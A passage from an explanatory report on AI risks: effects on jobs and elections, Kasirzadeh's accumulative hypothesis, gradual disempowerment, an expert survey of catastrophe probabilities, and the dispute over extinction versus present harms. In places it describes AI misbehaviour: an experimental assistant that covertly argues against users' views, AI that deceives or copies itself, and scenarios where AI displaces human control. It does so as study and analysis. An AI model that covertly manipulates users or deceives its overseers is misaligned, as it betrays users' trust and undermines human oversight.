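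The Danish study's two years end in about late 2024, before AI agents were in wide use. Because it compares adopters with other workplaces, it could also miss a fall in hiring that affected both. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, notes that other researchers have found weaker hiring of young workers in jobs exposed to AI in the United States and Britain, beginning in 2022. That start date slightly weakens the case that AI is the cause, since ChatGPT did not come out until 30 November 2022.

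AI has probably reduced entry-level hiring in some American occupations by an unknown amount, though much less than half. A bad start can still be costly. Philip Oreopoulos, Till von Wachter and Andrew Heisz found that Canadians who graduated in a typical recession initially earned about 9% less and took ten years to catch up. For most people, that loss is less severe than losing their livelihood.

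### Why adoption may be slower than invention

Narayanan and Kapoor offer an explanation for why such capable models have had so little effect on employment. In his talk, Narayanan distinguishes between inventing a method, such as the language model, building products with it, and getting people to use those products. Each stage has its own limit on how fast it can go. A model that passes the bar exam isn't yet a useful legal product, because lawyers don't spend their days answering exam questions. Once a product works, organisations still have to change how they operate to make use of it. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electricity because owners first had to redesign the buildings and the work.

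Narayanan cites estimates that 40% of American adults used generative AI but that it assisted only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. Assuming AI saves a quarter of the time in those hours, this implies a rise in labour productivity of 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. He also notes that in 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists because AI would obviously do better within five years, yet official projections show the profession growing for decades. Narayanan concludes that AI automates tasks, but that jobs may be more than bundles of tasks.

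Critics can reply that AI has recently spread much faster than electricity did. The estimates of working hours date from 2024, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite studies in which nearly half of American workers use AI. A firm can start using a chatbot without rebuilding its factory. An agent that can operate the firm's existing software may also do some of the reorganising itself, and a new firm can design its work around AI from the start. Even slow change can add up to a large loss, since a trade that loses 3% of its jobs every year loses almost half of them in 20 years.

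The Danish results favour Narayanan, because most employers in exposed occupations had adopted chatbots and neither pay nor hours changed. The large gap between the tasks models complete on benchmarks and those they handle inside AI companies also favours him. The American data on young workers favour his critics a little, since they suggest an average can hide rapid change in a few occupations. Narayanan's argument explains the record up to 2026 well, but it is a less reliable guide to what agents will do, because much of the evidence for it comes from chatbots that needed a person to direct every step.

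### Exposure, belief and votes

For AI to change the result of an election, voters have to encounter its output, it has to change what they believe or whether they act, and enough votes have to change. Most evidence concerns only one of these steps.

According to The Fulcrum's *AI Disinformation Could Be One of the Biggest Threats* (2026), many experts expected 2024 to be the "first AI election", with deepfakes flooding the American campaign. People were exposed to fewer deepfakes than these experts feared. Meta said that AI content made up less than 1% of the political misinformation its fact-checkers rated during that year's major elections. Kapoor and Narayanan examined 78 election deepfakes and found no intent to deceive in half of them. In the best-known deceptive case, thousands of New Hampshire Democrats received a call in a cloned version of Joe Biden's voice telling them not to vote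 in their primary, which Biden won easily.

Exposure was far greater in the 2026 midterms. Campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads, over 3,000 times as much as in 2024, and 90% of the ads came from Republican-affiliated groups, according to *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026). Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026) puts the 2024 figure at only about $50,000, so almost any serious use would have produced a very large multiple. Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) explains that its researchers find such ads through news reports, disclaimers and their own viewing. They miss some, and they include ads that AI merely enhanced. More than 70% of the AI campaign videos carried no disclosure, according to *Political campaigns have poured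 $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026).

None of these figures measures how many votes the ads changed. Much of the money would presumably otherwise have gone to ordinary ads, and political ads of any kind usually have small effects.

In October OpenAI reported that Iranian operatives had used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and tried to place almost 100 fabricated stories in small and medium-sized outlets. Some outlets published them, according to *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026).

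Only 8% of American adults had used a chatbot for information about the election, according to a Pew survey cited in *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026). The paper also reports an audit in which most answers on when, where and how to vote were about 92–95% accurate, with lower accuracy in Spanish. Wrong answers could still cause some people to miss a deadline.

There is strong experimental evidence that talking to an AI can change people's beliefs. In American trials by Hause Lin and colleagues, a conversation of about six minutes moved support for a presidential candidate by nearly four points on a 100-point scale, and about a third of the effect remained weeks later, according to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions*. Nature Asia points out that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, so the effect might differ in a real campaign. *The Levers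 of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 participants. Extra training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and better instructions made them up to 27% more persuasive. Both methods worked by putting more information into conversations, but they also made that information less accurate.

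In all these studies, researchers arranged for people to talk with persuasive chatbots. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested what happens when people choose their own topics. They gave 3,160 American voters a general-purpose assistant. For eight weeks, one group's assistant quietly argued against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Another group used a normal assistant and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

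The hidden campaign moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations and the single conversation by 0.36, roughly ten times as much. The researchers estimated that these shifts would equal 1 and 21 percentage points on a yes-or-no vote. One reason for the difference is that 40% of the campaign group never saw an argument about basic income, even after the researchers added economic news to steer people toward it. A passing remark also evidently persuades much less than a debate. If the campaign affected only the 60% who saw an argument, it moved them by about 0.057 standard deviations, less than a sixth of the open conversation's effect.

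Beliefs and actions can also change separately. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), 14,779 British adults took part in experiments on real petitions and donations. Talking to a persuasive AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in the other. The versions of the AI that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The AI changed attitudes mainly among people who had not supported the cause, but it increased signing mainly among existing supporters. A campaign could therefore use AI to get its supporters to vote without changing anyone's mind. However, signing a petition takes only a minute, and the participants were paid to have the conversation.

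As a rough upper estimate, chatbots would have moved the vote by about 1.7 points if everyone in the 8% who asked them about the election had been pushed the same way, in conversations as effective as the one in the American field experiment. That could decide a close race. But nearly every chatbot would have to favour one side openly, and opinions about well-known candidates are firmer than opinions about basic income. There is no evidence that anything like this has happened.

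*AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election* (Walker, 2026) reports that some experts worry less about voters believing fakes than about voters no longer believing real evidence. In an experiment by Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno, politicians who dismissed a true scandal as misinformation regained some support when the evidence was a written report, but not when it was a video. The experiment predates the best video generators, so video evidence may now be easier to dismiss.

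### The accumulative hypothesis

The measured harms to jobs and elections are modest so far. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, argues that modest harms could nevertheless add up to an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a decline from which civilisation never recovers. Her accumulative hypothesis has four premises:

1. Smaller harms from AI persist instead of healing.
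2. They interact, so that each makes others worse.
3. Together they erode the resilience of the economy, politics and other systems.
4. A shock that a healthier society would have survived then causes permanent collapse.

An invented example shows how much the second premise matters. Suppose AI adds 5 points of damage to a society every year, and people repair half of the existing damage. The damage settles at 10 points. If each existing point also causes 0.4 new points a year, it settles at 50. If each causes more than 0.5, the damage grows without limit, because it spreads faster than people can repair it. In general, the damage settles at d ÷ (r − k) if k is less than r, where d is the damage AI adds each year, r is the share people repair and k is the new damage each existing point causes in a year.

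The example can also include the last two premises. Suppose the society with 50 points of damage becomes overwhelmed above 60 points, so that people repair only 30% a year instead of half. It slowly recovers from a shock of 5 points. But a shock of 15 points, only 10 points larger, raises the damage to 65, where repair no longer keeps up, so the damage keeps growing and the society collapses.

Kasirzadeh contrasts this with a decisive catastrophe, in which a superintelligence with a badly chosen goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible, seizes the world's resources. In the decisive version, one system starts the disaster, reaches almost everything and meets no effective resistance. In the accumulative version, many ordinary systems do local damage, which spreads through particular connections, such as from banks to employers. The philosopher Toby Ord, whom she quotes, reserves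 the term "existential catastrophe" for a single decisive event. But there is no good reason to exclude gradual catastrophes by definition, because how a catastrophe happens matters less than whether people can recover from it.

Earlier economic shocks partly support the first two premises. David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson found that American towns which lost factory jobs to Chinese imports still had fewer jobs more than a decade later. With Kaveh Majlesi, they also found that politics became more polarised in the places most exposed to those imports. Economic harm can therefore last and spread into politics. But the national economy kept growing, so this evidence falls far short of supporting the fourth premise.

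### The "perfect storm" step by step

Kasirzadeh illustrates her hypothesis with a scenario set in 2040. Its first five steps build up over many years, and the others follow quickly:

| Step in the scenario | Evidence by the end of 2026 |
|---|---|
| Fakes and personalised propaganda ruin public debate | AI can persuade people who talk to it, but large effects on public debate are unproven |
| People use AI for large cyberattacks and new pathogens | Strong for cyberattacks in general, weak for novices making pathogens |
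| Surveillance spreads and trust falls | Surveillance has spread, but AI's effect on trust is unclear |
| Nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025 disappear | No general loss of jobs so far |
| Monitoring and profiling violate basic rights | Documented cases in several countries |
| An AI-driven attack cuts off power on three continents | No known attack of this size |
| Markets crash and people riot | Mixed evidence from past blackouts |
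| Distrust and failing AI systems prevent recovery | Plausible, but nobody has observed it on this scale |
| Regional conflicts become larger wars, and civilisation may never recover | None that involves AI |

Most of the evidence is for the build-up, and it supports the separate harms better than the connections between them. The table also shows that parts of the scenario assume AI more capable than today's. In the scenario's 2040, AI systems maintain and improve themselves, so the promised new jobs never appear.

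Blackouts are a useful test of the later steps. In July 1977, when New York City was nearly bankrupt and many residents were unemployed, an overnight blackout led to widespread looting and more than 3,000 arrests. In August 2003, a far larger blackout hit the city and much of the north-eastern United States and Canada, but there was little disorder. The contrast supports Kasirzadeh's claim that a weakened society handles the same kind of shock much worse. But New York recovered even from the 1977 blackout. When nearly all of Spain and Portugal lost power in April 2025, most customers had it back by the next morning, and there were no riots or market crash.

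The weakest claim is that collapse would be permanent. Kasirzadeh accepts that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity, but argues that today's world is much more closely connected, as covid-19 showed. The pandemic did spread worldwide in weeks, but world output fell by only about 3% in 2020 and passed its earlier level in 2021, partly because the same connections let scientists and companies share vaccines and supplies.

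### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes a related argument that doesn't depend on a final shock. It starts from the claim that economies and states serve people's interests partly because they need people. A government that depends on taxes from workers has to keep them reasonably healthy and content. If AI did most of the work, the government could fund itself with taxes from AI companies and would have less reason to listen to voters. Companies would also have less reason to make what ordinary people want, because those people would have less money to spend.

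In this argument, companies that profit from replacing workers then use their money to influence politicians and public opinion, which makes it harder for voters to protect their jobs. In the milder outcome, people stay rich but lose control over what happens. In the worse one, AI companies outbid them for land and energy until people struggle to meet basic needs. Chin models a similar path, in which widespread use of AI leads to lost jobs and then to people who can't afford to survive. Chin notes that much of the protection would have to come from managing how society adopts AI and making sure people's needs are met.

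Many oil states are dictatorships, which is some evidence that governments treat citizens differently when they don't need to tax them. Norway is an exception, but it was a stable democracy before it found oil, so strong institutions may protect people if they are already in place.

The word "gradual" describes the speed of this change more than the capability of the AI. Kulveit and colleagues assume that AI outcompetes people in almost all of society's functions, including decision-making, art and companionship. Such AI would be AGI or something beyond it, though not necessarily superintelligence. They report that workers' share of American output has stayed at around 60% for over a century. As long as employers need that much human work, the main mechanism can have only a limited effect.

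One part of the argument could apply sooner. Firms and students may invest less in skills they expect AI to replace, which would leave fewer skilled people and make replacement more attractive. The fall in hiring of young Americans is consistent with this, but caution among firms would produce the same fall.

### What would count for or against it

Jedlička (2026) argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that both gradual scenarios neglect how societies react to harm. He says that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit include only feedback that makes the danger worse, so the society they describe slides toward disaster without serious opposition. But people organise, strike, vote and pass laws, so in the earlier example, damage can increase r, the share that people repair. The EU's ban on apps that undress people, adopted after the Grok scandal, was a small reaction of this kind.

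The criticism is fair but slightly overstated. Kasirzadeh's account allows for temporary recoveries, and the citizens in it resist surveillance, though the government responds with more of it. Jedlička doesn't conclude that resistance makes the future safe, because he thinks fear of advanced AI could set off major social conflict. People's reactions might then replace a slow decline with a sudden crisis.

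Harms can also cancel each other out. If people stop trusting videos, deepfakes persuade fewer of them. Two campaigns with equally persuasive chatbots may largely offset each other. In the perfect storm scenario, a blackout lasting several days would stop the propaganda and switch off many of the cameras. Kasirzadeh's argument depends on harms reinforcing each other more than they cancel out, and a list of ways they could reinforce each other doesn't establish that.

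A harder problem is that the hypothesis is difficult to refute. Twenty calm years would be evidence against an imminent collapse, but a defender could say that society was still approaching the threshold. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that her model is too complex to be useful, and replies that its complexity is an advantage because it tells regulators to look for connections, thresholds and warning signs. That is a sensible research programme. But she leaves the choice of thresholds and warning signs to later work, and until someone names them the hypothesis can explain almost any outcome. These observations would help to test it:

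| What to measure | Evidence for | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery from outages and cyberattacks of similar size | Recovery takes longer over the years | Recovery gets faster or stays the same |
| The employment gap for young workers | It widens and spreads to older workers | It closes while AI use keeps growing |
| Places that lose the most work to AI | Trust and public order also worsen there, compared with similar places | They change no more than elsewhere |
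| Acceptance of election results | It falls most where AI fakes spread most | Exposure to fakes makes no difference |

Recovery time is probably the most useful of these, because it should change before a collapse. In the invented example, a society whose harms don't interact recovers from half the extra damage from a shock within a year. The one with 50 points of damage recovers from only a tenth in that time, because its existing damage keeps causing more. Ecologists deliberately pushed an American lake toward a sudden change in its food web and saw a similar slowdown more than a year before the change was complete.

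Societies are much harder to measure than lakes, and a slow recovery could have causes unrelated to AI, such as old equipment or budget cuts. Researchers would have to isolate AI's contribution by comparing hospitals, utilities or towns that suffer similar shocks but rely on AI to different degrees. Kasirzadeh proposes that regulators in each sector track such damage and share what they find, as financial regulators watch for losses that could spread between banks.

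## Expert estimates and the dispute over priorities

AI has not yet caused a catastrophe that killed a million people, so every published estimate of the chance of one is a judgment rather than a calculation from past cases. The most detailed collection of these judgments is the survey of 272 experts that produced the five-level severity scale.

### How the survey worked

Saeri and colleagues used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and may then change their own. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them. To qualify, a person needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI risk.

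Each expert rated only the risks they claimed to know about. For each one, they divided 100 points among the five severity levels according to how likely each level was by 2030. They did this once for "business as usual", in which governments and organisations add no new precautions against AI risks, and once for moderate mitigation, meaning pragmatic and cost-effective efforts. These are the average probabilities of the catastrophic level:

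| Risk | Business as usual | 95% interval | Moderate mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% |
| Misaligned AI | about 17% | | 9% |
| Environmental harm | 17% | | 12% |
| Competition | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% | 7% |

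(Misaligned AI means AI that acts against human goals or values. The first figure for environmental harm and the last for false information come from PPC Land, a trade news site.)

The experts estimated that under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. With mitigation, only five did, including inequality and unemployment at 11%, but none of the 24 fell below 5%. The experts may have imagined very different precautions from one another, because the researchers deliberately kept the description of mitigation short.

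Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) lists every risk in the table except misaligned AI and environmental harm. But Saeri and colleagues chose the five risks for their average severity across all levels. Misaligned AI and environmental harm both have a higher chance of catastrophe than false information, which is among the five.

### What the experts were estimating

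Axios opens with a one-in-five chance of dangerous capabilities or "mass harm that could kill millions". Further down, the article explains that a loss of $100 billion also counts as a catastrophe, even if nobody dies. Spread over five years, that is $20 billion a year worldwide. One expert thought it would be hard to keep the cost of discrimination by AI below that level with moderate mitigation, so discrimination alone could count as a catastrophe. The published averages don't show how much of each probability comes from deaths, financial losses or damage to institutions.

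The researchers also did not ask anyone to assume that AGI is far off. Their definition of dangerous capabilities includes deception and AI that spreads copies of itself, and it covers harm from criminals, misaligned systems and failures. The experts' written comments described very different futures. One expert, when rating competition, mentioned AI that improves itself. Another thought a single superintelligence less likely within five years than many narrow systems, each pursuing its own target and doing less damage. The survey therefore doesn't measure how likely a catastrophe would be if nobody built anything much more capable than today's AI. The short time horizon helps somewhat, because an expert who thinks superintelligence is very unlikely before 2030 must mostly have been rating lesser systems.

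It is also unclear how much of the estimated harm AI would add. Vasco Grilo, commenting on a post by one of the researchers, Slattery's *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI* (2026), asked how much the probabilities would change if they covered all sources of risk and not only AI. He suggested that if they hardly changed, AI might just have become associated with dangers that already existed. According to MIT FutureTech, the survey asked how likely each level of harm was "to occur from" a given risk, and did not mention a comparison with a world without AI.

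Some of the experts' comments suggest that Grilo's worry is justified. One said environmental risk was already severe without AI, though AI adds significantly to it. Another, quoted by PPC Land, pointed out that if AI cost 200 graphic designers a year's pay of $50,000 each, the harm would be well over $1 million even if society gained overall. This expert counted gross harm, while others may have subtracted the benefits.

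### Why the probabilities can't be added

The five probabilities that Axios lists add up to about 90%. Adding the minimum for all 24 risks gives more than 200%, which is impossible for a probability. The sum counts the same disaster several times. If two companies rush to release a model that helps someone make a biological weapon, the deaths could be counted under competition, dangerous capabilities and weapons.

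The chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 63% if the five risks were completely independent, but could be as low as 21.5% if they all described the same disasters. The experts never estimated this combined probability, and MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) advises against calculating it from these figures.

An average can also hide deep disagreement. If eight experts say 5% and two say 85%, the average is 21%, although no expert gave an estimate near that. Saeri and colleagues report that their experts differed sharply on how likely catastrophic outcomes were, particularly for risks with no historical record, such as misaligned AI and concentration of power. The 95% intervals show how much the average might change with another sample of similar experts, but not how wrong the experts might be.

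### The panel and the forecasters

People who study AI risk are probably more worried about it than most people. The researchers invited 826 people directly or through colleagues, and 163 of them took part. The rest of the panel came through other channels, including a public form where people could nominate themselves. About 79% of the panel lived in Europe or North America. The experts rated only their own field, and they may also be especially worried about it. But they gave their last answers before the war in Iran and the breach of Hugging Face, so they might give higher figures now.

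Skilled forecasters tend to give lower figures than specialists. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, specialists put the chance that AI would kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2030 at 0.35%. "Superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions, put it at 0.01%. The figures for human extinction caused by AI by 2100 were 3% and 0.38%. The 2030 figures aren't directly comparable with the survey's, because they cover only the deaths of about 800 million people or more, not financial losses.

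Saeri and colleagues say their results agree with those of forecasting platforms to within an order of magnitude. That is weak support, since a platform forecast of 2% would count as agreeing with an expert estimate of 20%. The forecasting question they cite also concerned a different event, in which AI causes 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in losses.

The forecasters aren't a reliable check either, because both groups in the tournament badly underestimated how fast AI would improve. The superforecasters gave it a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the specialists gave it 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025. But people can misjudge how fast AI will improve and still be right that it won't kill anyone.

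In the MIT survey, Saeri and colleagues argue that most risk frameworks would call a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years "intolerable" and require action, citing American guidelines for dams as an example. But an engineer can inspect a dam and study how similar dams failed, whereas Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their figures summarise beliefs, not measured frequencies. The figures are good evidence that many specialists are seriously worried, but much weaker evidence that the true probability of any particular catastrophe is above 10%.

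### The distraction argument

Even people who work on AI risk disagree about which risks should take priority. Saeri and colleagues asked experts to choose the three risks that concerned them most, and no more than 27% chose any one risk. The experts chose weapons and cyberattacks most often, followed by concentration of power.

The fiercest disagreement is over extinction. Bender, Hanna and others argue that talk of it draws attention away from people whom AI is already hurting, and a 2023 editorial in *Nature* made a similar complaint. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstruct the argument. Talk of extinction is supposed to have four effects:

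1. It increases hype and investment.
2. It helps technology executives dominate the policy debate while they argue for regulating themselves.
3. It lets companies steer the discussion toward future risks.
4. It leads politicians to write laws about future AI.

If these effects take attention from present harm, then talk of extinction is a distraction.

Swoboda and colleagues find little evidence for this. The success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the investment boom. Tobacco and energy executives also had great influence over policy, and they usually played down the risks of their products. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill about catastrophic risks from the largest models but signed several about deepfakes. One coauthor works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extinction risk. The paper therefore isn't neutral, but anyone can check its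 examples.

California's later record also counts against a simple trade-off. In autumn 2025 Newsom signed SB 53, which covers catastrophic risks, and two weeks later a law on companion chatbots, which covers harms to users such as suicide. Britain is a better example for the critics. Its government set up an AI Safety Institute in 2023, when it hosted a summit largely about extreme risks. In 2025 it renamed the body the AI Security Institute and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The government's stated reason was national security rather than extinction, but the narrower focus did leave out a present harm.

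Some critics object mainly to whose safety gets attention, rather than how much attention safety gets. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* argues that neither side of the debate properly describes what AI does to poorer countries. The paper doesn't dismiss the risk of extinction, but it questions whether that risk should rank first, and it points to the misinformation that Kenya suffered even before large language models. A worker in Nairobi has little influence over which risks a summit in England discusses. This is a strong argument for inviting different people, but it doesn't show that extinction is unlikely.

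### What frightening headlines do to people's concerns

The best test of the distraction argument so far concerns public opinion. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. They randomly assigned people to read five headlines with short opening texts about AI as a threat to humanity, its immediate harms or its benefits. A control group read nothing. They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the headlines would differ in subject but not in tone.

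Participants then rated catastrophic risks, immediate risks and benefits. They judged whether AI was capable of causing each outcome, how likely it was within ten years, and how large its impact would be if it happened. Not every experiment included all three questions.

Headlines about extinction did make people more worried about extinction. They raised ratings of AI's capability to cause such a disaster by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. If the distraction argument were right, concern about immediate harm should have fallen. These are the changes in how people who read the extinction headlines rated immediate harm, compared with the control group:

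| Rating of immediate harm | Earlier experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Capability (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only the first figure remained statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the large number of effects they tested, and it is evidence against distraction. The critics would predict the drop of 0.42 in perceived impact, but it narrowly missed significance and did not reappear in the third and largest experiment, where the result is precise enough to make a fall of more than about 0.2 points unlikely. Participants also considered immediate risks more likely than catastrophic ones, whichever headlines they had read.

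This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people stop caring about bias or lost jobs. It is weaker evidence about the effects of several years of such coverage. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes said only that the long-term discussion "is not automatically occurring at the expense of" alertness to present problems.

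### Why opinion can't settle how money is divided

A person can rate every risk nine out of ten, but a foundation with $10 million can't spend it twice, and a parliamentary committee with 20 days for hearings has to choose its subjects. Both might neglect present harms even if every voter cared about them as much as before. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this distinction and concludes that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals but leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential policy agendas can create a "visibility gap" around documented harms.

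Swoboda and colleagues cite evidence that organisations working on AI ethics kept their funding as worry about extinction grew, and that people searched for AI ethics at least as often as before. This rules out a collapse in funding or interest, but talk of extinction could still have been a distraction, since funding for AI ethics might have grown faster without it. To test this, researchers could compare hearings, grants and regulators' staffing before and after a sudden burst of attention to extinction, such as the one in spring 2023. They would also need to compare any changes with those in a field the burst didn't affect, such as online privacy.

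### Whether a small chance of extinction should dominate

If talk of extinction does take money from work on present harms, some people would say that it should, because extinction would be so much worse. *Big bang, low bar* answers the *Nature* editorial with a principle of risk management: the more disastrous a possible failure, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it.

The usual way to compare such risks is by expected value, which here means the number of lives at stake multiplied by the change in probability a project causes. In a hypothetical example, a foundation can afford only one of two projects. Project A is certain to save 1,000 lives from present harms. Project B reduces the chance that AI kills all 8 billion people this century from 1% to 0.99%, a cut of one in 10,000.

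| Project | Calculation | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 × 100% | 1,000 |
| B, if it works as claimed | 8 billion × 1 in 10,000 | 800,000 |
| B, if it cuts the risk by only 1 in 100 million | 8 billion × 1 in 100 million | 80 |
| B, if it has a 60% chance of cutting the risk by 1 in 10,000 and a 40% chance of raising it by as much | 800,000 × (0.6 − 0.4) | 160,000 |

If B works as claimed, it is 800 times better than A, counting only people alive today. Counting future generations makes the gap far larger. If 100 billion people would otherwise be born later, B saves another 10 million lives in expectation.

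The third row shows the most serious practical problem. A project's value depends on how much it reduces the risk, not on how large the risk is, and nobody can measure a reduction of one in 10,000 in the risk of something that has never happened. Researchers can check A's benefit, but B could be 800 times better than A or 12 times worse, depending on a guess about how much it reduces the risk. B might even increase the risk. OpenAI's founders, for example, wanted to make advanced AI safe, but the company started the race to release chatbots.

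Another objection is that this method can justify almost anything. If someone claims that a donation has a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quadrillion future people, its expected value is 1,000 lives, and claiming a larger number of people would raise it further. This is a good reason to distrust arguments that combine tiny probabilities with enormous stakes. It is less persuasive against a risk of 1%, since people insure their houses against fires that are less likely than that. A 1% risk lies between the superforecasters' and the specialists' estimates for this century.

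The example also assumes that present harm and extinction are separate. If Kasirzadeh is right that smaller harms weaken a society until it can't survive a shock, then Project A also reduces the chance of a permanent collapse. Some duties don't depend on expected value. The police owed Angela Lipps a proper check of her alibi, however likely extinction was, and a government can't excuse jailing an innocent woman by pointing to a more valuable project.

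Expected value therefore supports spending a lot on extinction risk, particularly while few people work on it and the next project is likely to be good. It doesn't support spending everything on it, because the best projects get funded first and later ones achieve less. The same reasoning applies to catastrophes short of extinction, such as an engineered pandemic.

### Remedies that serve both concerns

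The choice matters less if the same measures reduce both kinds of harm. Brauner and Chan (2023), in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, argue that they often do, because the harms have common causes. They helped organise the May 2023 statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. One cause they identify is that developers can't reliably make AI do what they intend. For example, a healthcare AI system meant to direct care to the patients who needed it most used past spending as a measure of need. It discriminated against Black patients because hospitals had spent less on them. A far more capable system with a badly chosen target could do far more damage. Another cause is competition combined with weak accountability.

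They propose four remedies:

- public oversight of computing power and data
- independent audits and safety standards
- human oversight of critical decisions, and no lethal autonomous weapons
- more money for safety and for research on social effects.

Audits are probably the best example of a shared remedy. An auditor who looks for bias runs different tests from one who looks for hacking ability, but both need access to the model and a law that protects them from the company. Human oversight could also help with both kinds of harm, as long as it doesn't become the 20-second formality that Israeli officers described. Oversight of computing power is less useful against present harm, because the Dutch benefits model and the software that led police to Lipps needed far too little computing to be covered by it.

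Brauner and Chan accept that the two kinds of work sometimes differ, and Swoboda and colleagues give an example. Someone worried about present harm may want developers to remove biased and abusive text from training data, while someone worried about a misaligned superintelligence may think this does nothing to prevent extinction and prefer that the same engineers test whether models deceive their evaluators. Even here the methods overlap, since O'Brien and colleagues filtered training data to keep information about dangerous biology out of open-weight models.

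The conflict is harder to avoid when a precaution against catastrophe causes a present harm. To catch the rare person who asks a chatbot for help with a pathogen, a company has to scan millions of other people's conversations. Many of those people will have told the chatbot about an illness, an affair or their politics, and a government could demand the same records to find its critics. Strict limits on what the company keeps and who may see it would reduce that danger, but they would also make it harder to notice someone who spreads their questions over several months.
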